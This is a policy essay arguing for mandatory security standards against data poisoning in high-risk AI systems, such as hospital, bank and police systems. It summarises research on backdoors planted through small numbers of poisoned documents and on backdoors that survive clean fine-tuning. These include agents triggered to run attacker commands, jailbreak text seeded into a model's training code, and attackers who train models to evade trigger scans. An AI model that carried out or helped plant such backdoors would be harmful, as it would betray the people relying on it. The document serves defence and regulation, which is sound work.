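# Mandatory security standards against data poisoning in high-risk AI systems

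## Data poisoning and the purpose of a security standard

Data poisoning means adding, changing or removing data that an AI system is trained on, or uses while it runs, to make the system behave as an attacker wants. Hospitals use AI to read scans, banks to flag suspicious payments and police forces to match faces, and all of these systems depend on data that many people have handled. The European Union's AI Act requires safeguards against poisoning only for systems it classes as high-risk, and other governments are weighing similar rules. The requirements a rule can sensibly impose depend on how a model learns, where someone can interfere with it, and how hard the damage is to undo.

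### How a model learns, and where the data can go wrong

A machine-learning model begins as a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers supply examples, such as past payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, and a training program adjusts the parameters until the model's answers match the labels. The developer then saves the parameters in a file, which is the model. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, uses the example of a stop sign. The training program picks out patches of red and the shapes of four letters, and the model contains no other information about what a stop sign is. Nobody writes down a rule that an inspector could read. Whoever controls the examples therefore partly controls the model's behaviour.

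Interference can start when developers collect the data. Developers of large language models, which generate text, gather pages from an enormous number of websites. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and if the owner of an address lets it lapse, a stranger can buy it and change the content at that address. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, puts the cost of poisoning one such dataset at as little as $60.

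Next, someone has to label the examples. The Belfer Center warned that developers often give this slow work to non-experts or outside firms, which makes it hard to be sure who has handled the data. A labeller can poison a fraud-detection model without having access to it, by marking fraudulent payments as genuine.

Few hospitals or banks train a large model from scratch. They or their suppliers fine-tune a pre-trained model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. An attacker can corrupt that dataset, or corrupt the model before it arrives. Tampering with a pre-trained model or component that others build on is known as model poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also applies the term to cases where several organisations train one model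 jointly and one of them sends in corrupted updates. An intruder with access to the server can also simply replace a finished model, which, as the Belfer Center pointed out, is an ordinary computer file.

The risk continues after release. A bank may retrain its fraud model every few months on its own records of which payments turned out to be fraudulent, and a hospital may do the same with patient records. Anyone who can write to those records, whether a clerk, an intruder or a customer whose transactions are recorded there, can influence the next version of the model. The real attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list all worked this way. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under 24 hours in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour. Attackers also fed altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service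 that identifies malicious files, so that it would misclassify that family. None of these attacks took place in a hospital, a bank or a police force, and Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning as difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training.

Finally, many systems look up documents while they run. A hospital assistant might answer questions from a folder of clinical guidelines, and someone who alters a guideline alters the answers without changing the model's parameters. Experts disagree on whether this is poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks through run-time documents as indirect prompt injection instead. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, extends the definition of data poisoning to data used during operation or retrieval. The broader definition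 is safer for a rule, because a duty that covered only "training data" would leave the folder of guidelines unprotected.

### What an attacker can achieve

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. In an early demonstration, researchers trained a spam filter on junk emails filled with words from ordinary correspondence, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Other attackers want the model to make one particular mistake. The Belfer Center gives the example of a face-recognition lock that should admit Alice and reject Bob. An attacker replaces some of the training pictures of Alice with pictures of Bob, and the lock then lets Bob in as Alice while treating everyone else correctly.

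A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, built a backdoor into models that classify handwritten digits. They put a small white square in the corner of some training images and labelled those images as zeros. The models then classified almost any digit with the square as a zero. For comparison, they trained other models on data with random wrong labels. The results below are for two common types of model, with 5% of the training images altered.

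| Model and training data | Correct on normal test images | Triggered images read as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, clean data | 90.05% | – |
| Logistic regression, wrong labels | 87.65% | – |
| Logistic regression, backdoor | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| Random forest, clean data | 94.75% | – |
| Random forest, wrong labels | 94.20% | – |
| Random forest, backdoor | 94.80% | 100% |

The test set held 2,000 images, so the backdoored logistic regression model got one more image right than the clean one. A buyer who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to reject the backdoored model. Even the wrong labels barely changed the accuracy of the random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. The models were small and the trigger was crude and visible, so the figures don't indicate how often an attack on a hospital system would succeed, but they show that a normal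 accuracy test can miss a backdoor completely.

To exploit a backdoor, an attacker must later get the trigger into the system's input, which gives a defender a second chance to stop the attack. This helps a bank less if its customers submit their own documents, because an attacker can pose as a customer and submit a document containing the trigger.

### Poisoning, honest mistakes and trick inputs

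Intent separates poisoning from error. Khan and Abusaqer gave random wrong labels to randomly chosen images, which is roughly what a tired labeller would do by accident. An investigator who saw only the dataset could not tell whether the mislabelling was deliberate.

Bias can occur even when every training record is accurate and nobody meant any harm. For example, a diagnostic model trained mostly on patients at one city hospital may do badly elsewhere. Models also get worse as the world changes, which specialists call drift. NSA's rule of thumb is that a slow decline suggests drift and a sudden change suggests an attack. This may help with a poisoned spam filter, but it is little use against a backdoor, which does not change average performance, or against an attacker who works slowly.

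A duty to keep data accurate is aimed at carelessness, but anyone drafting a security duty has to assume that somebody is deliberately choosing errors that the accuracy check will miss.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool a finished model, also fall outside the definition. Someone who sticks tape on a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it has corrupted neither the training data nor the parameters, so better records of where the data came from would not have helped. CEN-CENELEC treats these attacks as a separate threat with its own measures.

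### Why a poisoned model is hard to repair

A programmer can fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting the faulty code and releasing an update. A poisoned model has no faulty line to correct, because the same parameters produce both its unwanted and its legitimate behaviour. In 2019 the Belfer Center concluded that nobody could patch such weaknesses like ordinary bugs. Later research has shown that poisoned models can be repaired under certain conditions, so that conclusion was too strong.

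Deleting the bad data and retraining works only if the owner finds enough of that data. *Potion* (2024) explains that undiscovered poisoned examples put the trigger back into the new model.

Further training on clean data is cheaper, but it may not remove a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. After the agents were trained on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on one benchmark and every time on another. The researchers had poisoned those models heavily, at rates of 50% and 25%, so a backdoor created with less poisoned data might fade sooner.

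There are also methods for making a model "unlearn" chosen examples without full retraining. *MUBox* (2025) tests such methods on the assumption that the owner already knows which examples are poisoned. Even then, the results vary with the method and the attack. One method could not maintain accuracy when the number of examples to forget rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

The most encouraging result comes from Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026). In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, they compared a language model's internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger. Much of the difference lay along a single direction in the mathematical space that describes this activity, so they edited the model's parameters to prevent activity along that direction. At first, removing the backdoor also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, because the two overlapped inside the model, and they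 had to add a step to protect the refusals. With that step, the method outperformed the other defences they tested and cut the success rate of one difficult type of attack to zero. But it requires knowing the trigger, and a hospital with a poisoned model usually won't know it. *Patcher* (2026) addresses a situation closer to the hospital's, in which the defender has the model and one reported bad answer, but no access to the fine-tuning data.

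Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. No general test can therefore certify a model as clean. It makes more sense to exclude bad data from the start and to keep the records that a later repair would need.

### Laws, standards, codes and contracts

A law binds everyone within its scope, and the state can penalise those who break it, but laws tend to give little detail about method. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 76*, a law firm's online copy of one of the AI Act's explanatory paragraphs, names data poisoning and calls for providers of high-risk systems to take "suitable measures, such as security controls". A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. High-risk is the Act's term for certain sensitive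 uses and safety-related products. An engineer at a medical software company could not work out from the recital which measures to take.

A technical standard, written by committees of specialists, sets out in detail what to do, how to test the result and what to document. CEN-CENELEC's draft, which went out for comment in May 2026, has separate clauses on preventing data poisoning, detecting it, responding to it, resolving it and limiting its effects. Under the draft, a provider can replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another, as long as it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

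Following a standard is normally voluntary, but in the EU a standard can gain legal weight in stages. The European Commission asks the standards bodies to write one in support of a particular law, the committee drafts it, and national bodies comment and vote. If they adopt it, it becomes a harmonised standard, and the Commission can cite it in the EU's Official Journal. That citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider may still choose another method but has to show that it is good enough, and many will follow the standard because that is easier. The draft on AI cybersecurity began with a Commission request, and one of its annexes links it to the AI Act's requirements. Elsewhere, a legislature can give a standard legal weight more directly by writing it into the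 law.

Voluntary codes and guidance have no such mechanism. NIST states that its catalogue of attacks does not have the force of law. An organisation that signs a code and then ignores it may be embarrassed, but regulators will not usually fine it for that alone.

A buyer can make any standard compulsory for its supplier by writing it into their contract, but the condition binds only the parties who sign. The NSA advises organisations to consider requiring a formal certificate from whoever sells them data or models. The certificate it describes attests that the product is free from *known* compromised data, so a supplier who had never looked could honestly sign it. Some buyers may also lack the bargaining power to set such conditions. The Belfer Center doubted that a single police department could get strict security terms from a large vendor, and proposed that governments require compliance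 from any company that sells them AI.

### Provenance records and model integrity

A standard against poisoning can require things that an inspector can check, such as a provenance record, which shows where data came from, who handled it and what was changed. The NSA recommends keeping this record in a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite, so that no single employee can alter the history unnoticed. It also recommends a hash for each item of data. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes even slightly.

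Such a record can expose tampering before training begins. It is also useful afterwards, because an organisation that traces an attack to one contractor can remove everything that contractor supplied, including the poisoned examples it failed to spot. But a record of where data came from does not prove that the data is accurate. If a clerk with a valid login enters false diagnoses, the record will show nothing wrong. Pages gathered from the open web are even harder to verify, since there is often no agreed original to compare them with.

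The other demand is for model integrity, the assurance that a model is the one its maker trained and released, without unauthorised changes. The same tools apply here. The maker publishes a signed hash of the model file, and the deployer (the hospital, bank or police force that uses the system) recalculates the hash before switching the model on. The hashes will differ if someone swapped the file on the way, but they will still match if someone poisoned the model during training, so the deployer also needs evidence about the supplier's data. Legitimate fine-tuning changes the file too, so whoever does it has to issue a new hash and sign the new version.

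## How little poisoned data is enough

How strict these requirements need to be depends on how much bad data an attacker has to get past them. Researchers who studied the poisoning of large language models used to express this amount as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, one team showed that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of a model's pretraining data, the general text it learns from first, could plant several kinds of backdoor. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words and fragments of words), and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens. If attackers always needed the same share, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and attackers would have to poison more of it.

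Other early work examined whether attackers could reach the data at all. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an attacker could buy $60 worth of lapsed web addresses and control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the 400 million captioned images in that public dataset. They left open how many of those images an attacker would need, and whether the number would rise as models and datasets grew.

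### The 2025 pretraining experiments

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

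The simple backdoor was meant to let the model write normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then make it produce gibberish. The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts and compared its output with and without the trigger. They measured perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, which is very high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text is noticeably worse at that point.

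The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them.

In tests that took less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

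The fine-tuning runs are closer to what a hospital or bank would do. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern when the researchers fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the Llama models still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard benchmarks.

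The study left large gaps. Souly and colleagues trained nothing bigger than 13 billion parameters, and they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the further training that turns a raw model into a product. They also did not test complicated behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise objects that making a small model write gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Every model in the study generated text, so the figure of 250 may not apply to other kinds of model, such as a fraud detector or a scan reader.

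### What this means for a percentage limit

A standard might limit corrupted records to, for instance, 0.01% of the training data. The table shows how such a limit would work if 250 corrupted records were enough for an attack at any scale.

| Records in the dataset | 250 records as a share | Bad records a 0.01% limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.025% | 100 |
| 10 million | 0.0025% | 1,000 |
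| 100 million | 0.00025% | 10,000 |

At a million records, the percentage limit would rule out the attack. At ten million, it would allow four times as many poisoned records as the attacker needs, and the allowance would keep growing with the dataset, so the developers with the most data would face the weakest rule. A fixed number wouldn't help much, because an inspector can't count poisoned records that nobody has found. It makes more sense to control who can add records, and how many, than to set a tolerance for poisoned ones.

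A percentage limit can still be useful for general data quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a set fraction of the training text without planting a trigger, then compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of an identical model trained on clean data. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly fit the formula Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the corrupted fraction and C and a are positive numbers that depend on model size and training length. The damage therefore grows with the share of bad data, and adding clean data dilutes it. This makes a ceiling on the rate of labelling errors reasonable, although it should not be treated as protection against a backdoor.

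The number of poisoned examples needed is not always nearly constant, even for deliberate attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a fine-tuning attack that gives a model a hidden preference, and found that the attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data.

### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

Developers usually train a pretrained model for several more rounds on carefully chosen data before releasing it. If this removed the effects of poisoned web data, a standard could concentrate on the later rounds.

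Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. When the trigger was something that occurs naturally in the user's request, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. On ordinary tasks, the poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones.

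These figures allow for 32 attempts, which is generous, and the success rate for a single attempt would be lower. With a rare trigger that the attacker has to place in the agent's input, even the largest model reached only 10.5%. The poisoned share of 0.1% also amounted to around 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 documents, using the rare trigger and a single training run, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That effect is weak, even with ten times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, so dangerous behaviour that has to last through later training probably takes more than 250. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective trigger with so few documents.

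In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) got a more reassuring result for a different kind of poison. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, with no trigger. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the models' preference for the favoured company rose by about 19 percentage points at every model size. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

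Larger models kept more of the backdoor in one study and less of the bias in the other. One possible explanation, which neither team tested, is that clean training examples never contain the trigger, so they don't weaken a backdoor, while a general preference affects ordinary answers, so later training can weaken it.

Attempts to plant a backdoor can also fail. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, deliberately included harmless triggers in the pretraining data. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes one in the 8-billion-parameter version, a short Latin phrase meant to switch the output from English to French. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that the triggers did not work reliably in its first tests of the released models, and suggests that the developers may have included too few examples.

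### How well defences work

A developer can try to filter out poisoned data before training. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports the best recent result, for a filter that works on images paired with text. The filter caught at least 90% of the poisoned examples in each of 19 datasets, while three competing filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% on average. Even 90% may be too low if a small fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack, because an attacker who plants 2,500 documents and loses 90% of them still has 250.

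Filters have done much worse on poisoned text written to look ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual examples in data contributed by the public. In most configurations, the programs found no poisoned examples. The best score was 0.378, on a scale where 1 means finding every poisoned example with no false alarms. Draganov and colleagues gave one of their filters a full description of the attack, and it still caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples.

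Language models aren't a reliable substitute for human reviewers in checking data for errors either. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three people looked for factual and logical mistakes in deliberately faulty text and code. Their agreement with each other was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Six language models given the same instructions scored between 0.16 and 0.57 for agreement with the human verdicts.

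The alternative is to examine the finished model. Khilar (2026) searched for triggers in a model's parameters without running the model, and recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, though the models were small, with a few hundred million parameters each (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*). When Khilar tested the method against an attacker who knew how it worked and had trained the model to evade it, it recovered none of 16 triggers. A standard can reasonably require such scans, since they are inexpensive to run and will catch careless attackers, but a clean result is weak evidence that a careful attacker hasn't planted a backdoor.

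### Poisoning outside the laboratory

In the experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data. But an outsider has to post them on the web and hope that a developer's crawler (a program that copies web pages) collects them and the developer's filters don't remove them.

Graf and colleagues estimated how likely text posted in public comment sections is to reach the final training dataset. They simulated the process on stored copies of real pages to avoid harming any website. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750. They estimated that an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to post on between 100,000 and 1 million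 pages. Automated posting could do that, though websites' defences against bots might stop much of it.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the kind of gibberish Souly and colleagues used, but left about two-thirds of planted false claims in the text.

Activists are already trying to spoil web data for AI companies. Poison Fountain, a project that became public in January 2026, gives website owners an endless stream of faulty text and code to serve to AI crawlers, and its website says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reported that five people were involved and that the idea came largely from the 2025 pretraining study.

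The study by Souly and colleagues is a poor guide to what Poison Fountain can do, because every poisoned document in it paired the same trigger with the same behaviour. Poison Fountain produces many unrelated mistakes with no common trigger. That is closer to the general corruption that Halder and colleagues examined, where the damage depends on the share of bad data, and five people would struggle to corrupt a noticeable share of the web.

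Zhang and colleagues measured the spread of this material by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. They looked for the output of Poison Fountain and of crawler traps, which generate endless meaningless pages to waste a crawler's time. The archive stored 564 different documents of this kind between January and June 2026. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and all 564 came from sites run by the makers of the tools. One page from a trap also got into FineWeb, a widely used training dataset. They did not show that any of this material had harmed a model.

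Filters can miss poisoned code. About two-thirds of the Poison Fountain code samples checked contained errors such as broken logic, yet 93.6% of its code passed a published filter that developers use to select training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filter checks the form of a file, not whether the program works. If volunteers produced much more of this code, the filter would let most of it through. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warned of a "huge risk of collateral damage". A hospital could be harmed without being targeted if its supplier trained on the same web pages.

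The clearest effects on the public in 2026 involved systems that look things up while they run. In February a journalist published a web page with an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later, according to *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a post on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog. Developers don't retrain their models that quickly, so despite the post's title, the chatbots had almost certainly found the page by searching. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Google's AI search summaries presented an invented cat, which wore a top hat and spoke Cantonese, as real.

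Those false claims were harmless, but others have been less so. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses feeding false information to AI systems. Such groups once got the claim that President Trump had died of rabies into an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo.

These attacks need even fewer documents than a backdoor. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an experiment in which five planted documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. The hospital assistant with its folder of guidelines is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

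The attacks on Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal are the best-documented cases in which someone deliberately corrupted what a working system learned. The evidence on hospitals, banks and police forces comes from experiments, including several on medical models. The lack of confirmed cases in these sectors is only mildly reassuring, because organisations that don't check for backdoors are unlikely to find them.

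## Should the standards be compulsory? Proposals, objections and earlier security laws

Experts who agree that AI systems are open to attack disagree about whether governments should order organisations to check their systems. Some want regulators to require security programmes for the riskiest uses, while others would rather rely on existing cybersecurity law, the government's buying power or voluntary guidance. The European Union has chosen compulsory rules for high-risk systems, and some medical researchers want compulsory tests for clinical AI. The proposals below are all from the United States, where the question is more open.

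### Comiter's compliance programme

In the 2019 Belfer Center report, Marcus Comiter, then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes modelled on the security rules that card companies impose on shops. Regulators would make them compulsory for government systems and high-risk private ones. Other private users could decide for themselves, because he did not want to hold back a young technology.

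Under Comiter's proposal, an organisation would run a suitability test before building an AI system. It would ask how much value the system adds, how easily someone could attack it, how much damage an attack would do, what would be lost by not using it, and whether something other than AI could do the job. The organisation could then choose full automation, AI under human supervision, or no AI at all. Comiter also wanted organisations to test systems already in use and take some of them offline if they failed.

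He considered a social network that uses AI to remove extremist posts. The filter is vulnerable to attack, but a successful attack would leave the network no worse off than if it had no filter, and there are too many posts for people to check by hand. He concluded that AI was still suitable if staff periodically audited the results. A hospital's AI scan reader might be harder to justify, since radiologists can do the work without it and a false all-clear from a poisoned system could be worse than no advice.

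An organisation that went ahead would then have to ask whether an adversary could have altered what was being recorded, who prepared the data afterwards and which cases were missing. If the answers were worrying, it would remove the suspect data or prepare it again. It would also have to guard its datasets and models more closely, watch for intruders and write a plan for responding to an attack. Comiter also wanted it to keep a map of which systems use the same data. A hospital group that discovered a corrupted dataset would then know at once which of its other systems had trained on it.

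Comiter suggested a different body to run or impose the programme in each field.

| Use of AI | Who would be responsible |
|---|---|
| Military | The Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
| Police | The Department of Justice, which could make compliance a condition of grants |
| Social networks | Congress, through legislation |
| Self-driving cars | The Department of Transportation or its road-safety agency |
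| Other consumer products | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency |

He would require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop attacks, but did not expect them to stop every one. Regulators might treat a company more leniently after an attack if it had carried out the suitability test in good faith. This is sensible, because no general test can certify a model as clean. But it also gives companies a reason to produce good paperwork whether or not their systems are secure.

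### Proposals that stop short of a new law

In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* (2021), James Dempsey and Andrew Grotto, who both worked on technology policy at Stanford, argued that cybersecurity policies should cover AI by default because AI is software. They concentrated on vulnerability disclosure policies, which tell outside researchers how to report a flaw and commit the organisation to dealing with it. American federal agencies already had to have such policies. Dempsey and Grotto wanted the government to state explicitly that the policies covered AI models and training data, because many organisations would otherwise assume that they didn't.

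They also wanted the government to use its purchasing power. A 2021 presidential order had called for a "software bill of materials", a list of the components inside a product, and they proposed that the list for an AI product should name every pre-trained model used to build it. If someone later found a backdoor in one of those models, buyers could look up whether they were affected. Such a list is cheap to produce and easy to check, but it helps only after someone finds the backdoor.

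Disclosure works less well for AI than for ordinary software in one respect. A researcher who finds a software bug usually gives the developer time to fix it before publishing. Dempsey and Grotto pointed out that many attacks on AI have no known fix, so waiting achieves little, and the organisation may have to limit the damage or withdraw the model.

In July 2022, Stanford and Georgetown University held a workshop on attacks on AI with specialists from industry, government and universities. The workshop's report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), advised against comprehensive legislation on liability because understanding of the law was "still too immature". Dempsey, who signed the report, explained the hesitation in *Addressing the Security Risks of AI* (2023), an article for the legal website Lawfare. It was unclear, Dempsey wrote, what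 an AI security law would look like or how it would differ from cybersecurity law in general.

The group instead asked agencies with existing powers over cybersecurity to explain how those powers apply to AI and to issue concrete guidance on minimum security standards. The FTC, for example, has brought many cases against companies that failed to protect customer data, and it might treat exaggerated claims about a model's robustness as deceptive. But Musser and colleagues acknowledged that the FTC's authority over poor security is uncertain and that no general American law gives most companies clear cybersecurity duties. Applying existing law to AI would leave these gaps in place, though they matter less for hospitals and banks because health and financial data already have their own rules.

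*How to improve cybersecurity for artificial intelligence*, a policy brief from the Washington research institute Brookings, proposes that governments set baseline requirements, such as an audit or a certificate, and hold developers who ignore them liable if an attacker then poisons their systems. Companies would remain free to decide how to protect themselves. However, a patient harmed by a poisoned system could sue only after learning that someone had tampered with the model, and well-made backdoors are hard to detect.

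The most recent proposal relies mainly on voluntary measures but includes some compulsion. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, asked NIST to write voluntary security standards, with three levels, for companies that build the most advanced models. The lowest level would protect against criminals and insiders with up to $1 million to spend, and the highest against a state that could assign 1,000 people and close to $1 billion to an attack. They also proposed a centre where developers and security agencies could exchange information about threats, and exercises in which experts try to poison models at companies that volunteer. By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for advanced developers that hold large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure.

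Both reports emphasize sharing information, but companies can share only what they have noticed. Musser and colleagues admitted that many security teams lack the skills to detect an attack on an AI system and may have little incentive to look for one or report it. A voluntary exchange would probably help large developers with specialist staff more than a small hospital supplier that has never tested for a backdoor.

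### The argument for compulsion

The case for a compulsory standard rests on four premises:

1. Poisoning harms people other than the developer.
2. Buyers cannot tell whether someone has poisoned a model.
3. Known measures reduce the risk.
4. An authority can check whether an organisation has taken those measures.

If developers don't bear the harm and buyers can't see the risk, developers have little commercial reason to pay for prevention. A rule will help only if the measures work and somebody can check them.

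**Harm to other people.** A poisoned AI system can harm people who neither built it nor use it. A poisoned face-matching system, for example, could lead police to jail the wrong man overnight. Sceptics can reply that this has not happened yet. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that helped organise the 2022 workshop, has observed that attacks on AI have been less disruptive in the real world than in the laboratory. Some people at the workshop told Dempsey that digital systems have so many ordinary flaws that attackers don't yet need to target the AI. However, Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on. This allowed users to get past the model's safeguards. The case shows that poisoning can reach a major model, but nobody has traced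 an injury or a wrongful arrest to it.

A better objection is that developers pay for bad security anyway, because customers leave and victims sue. Opponents of data breach disclosure laws made a similar argument in the 2000s. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) cites industry surveys in which businesses bore around 90% of the cost of identity theft and fraud. A bank with a poisoned fraud detector would likewise lose a lot of its own money.

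Customers do not always leave, however. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined sales at Home Depot, the American home-improvement chain, after criminals stole 56 million card numbers from it in 2014. The data covered 20 weeks of debit-card sales at 302 stores, beginning nine weeks before the theft became public. Customers can switch easily only if a competitor is nearby, so the study compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main rival, with 114 that were farther away. It found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost sales relative to the others after the news broke.

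The estimated change in sales was close to zero, but its margin of error would allow for a fall of about 16%. The figures for customer visits were more precise and make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The method would also miss customers who avoided all Home Depot stores equally. Still, this theft was enormous and made national news, while a poisoned model may never be discovered.

Lawsuits are a weak deterrent too. Musser and colleagues found that American courts almost never rule clearly on who is liable for a security failure. The premise therefore holds well for policing and medicine. In banking, it is weaker for fraud detection, where the bank's own money is at stake, than for AI that decides who gets a loan.

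An ordinary trial before purchase can miss a backdoor. Instead of imposing a security standard, a law could require developers to disclose where their data and pre-trained models came from, and let buyers decide. Disclosure has worked elsewhere. Romanosky and colleagues cite research showing that when restaurants had to display hygiene grades, their inspection scores rose and fewer people fell ill from food.

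Those grades came from inspectors who could walk into a kitchen and see whether it was dirty. A hospital manager cannot judge training datasets in the same way by reading a list of them. Dempsey and Grotto also warned that naming a model's training data may make the model easier to attack, a risk that restaurants don't face. Comiter suggested letting a trusted third party examine a system instead of publishing everything about it. Buyers lack a reliable verdict more than they lack information, which is an argument for independent inspection.

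A law written too early could require everyone to adopt a technique that turns out to be useless or harmful. In 2023 Musser and colleagues thought it unclear whether a general defence against several types of attack was possible, and said that retraining a model to remove a weakness can make it worse at its normal work. Brookings noted that making a model more robust to poisoning can also cause it to reveal more about the individual records it learned from, such as patient files.

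This is a good reason to avoid prescribing a particular filter or scan, but a poor reason to leave out controls that don't depend on recognising poison, such as limiting who can change a training record or checking that nobody has swapped a model file. Even an imperfect filter makes an attack harder. Banerjee and Aarne calculated that if a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker who needed 250 documents would have to plant 250,000. That is still only about 0.0003% of the text in a very large training set, so a government might manage it, but it would be much harder for a lone prankster. The calculation optimistically assumes that the filter throws away no good data.

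Evidence from experiments and ordinary cybersecurity supports this premise. It is strong enough to justify requiring basic controls, but not to show how much the number of attacks would fall.

**Can compliance be checked?** An inspector may find a complete set of policies in an organisation that ignores them. Testing the model may not reveal the problem either, since Banerjee and Aarne consider tests that only examine a model's answers unlikely to uncover even a basic backdoor. But an inspector can test some controls directly, for example by recalculating the hash of a model file or by sitting at a clerk's computer and trying to change a training record without leaving a trace. Compliance with these controls can be checked, but it is doubtful whether the same is true of a vaguer duty to "manage poisoning risk". Earlier security rules can help to show how well inspection works in practice.

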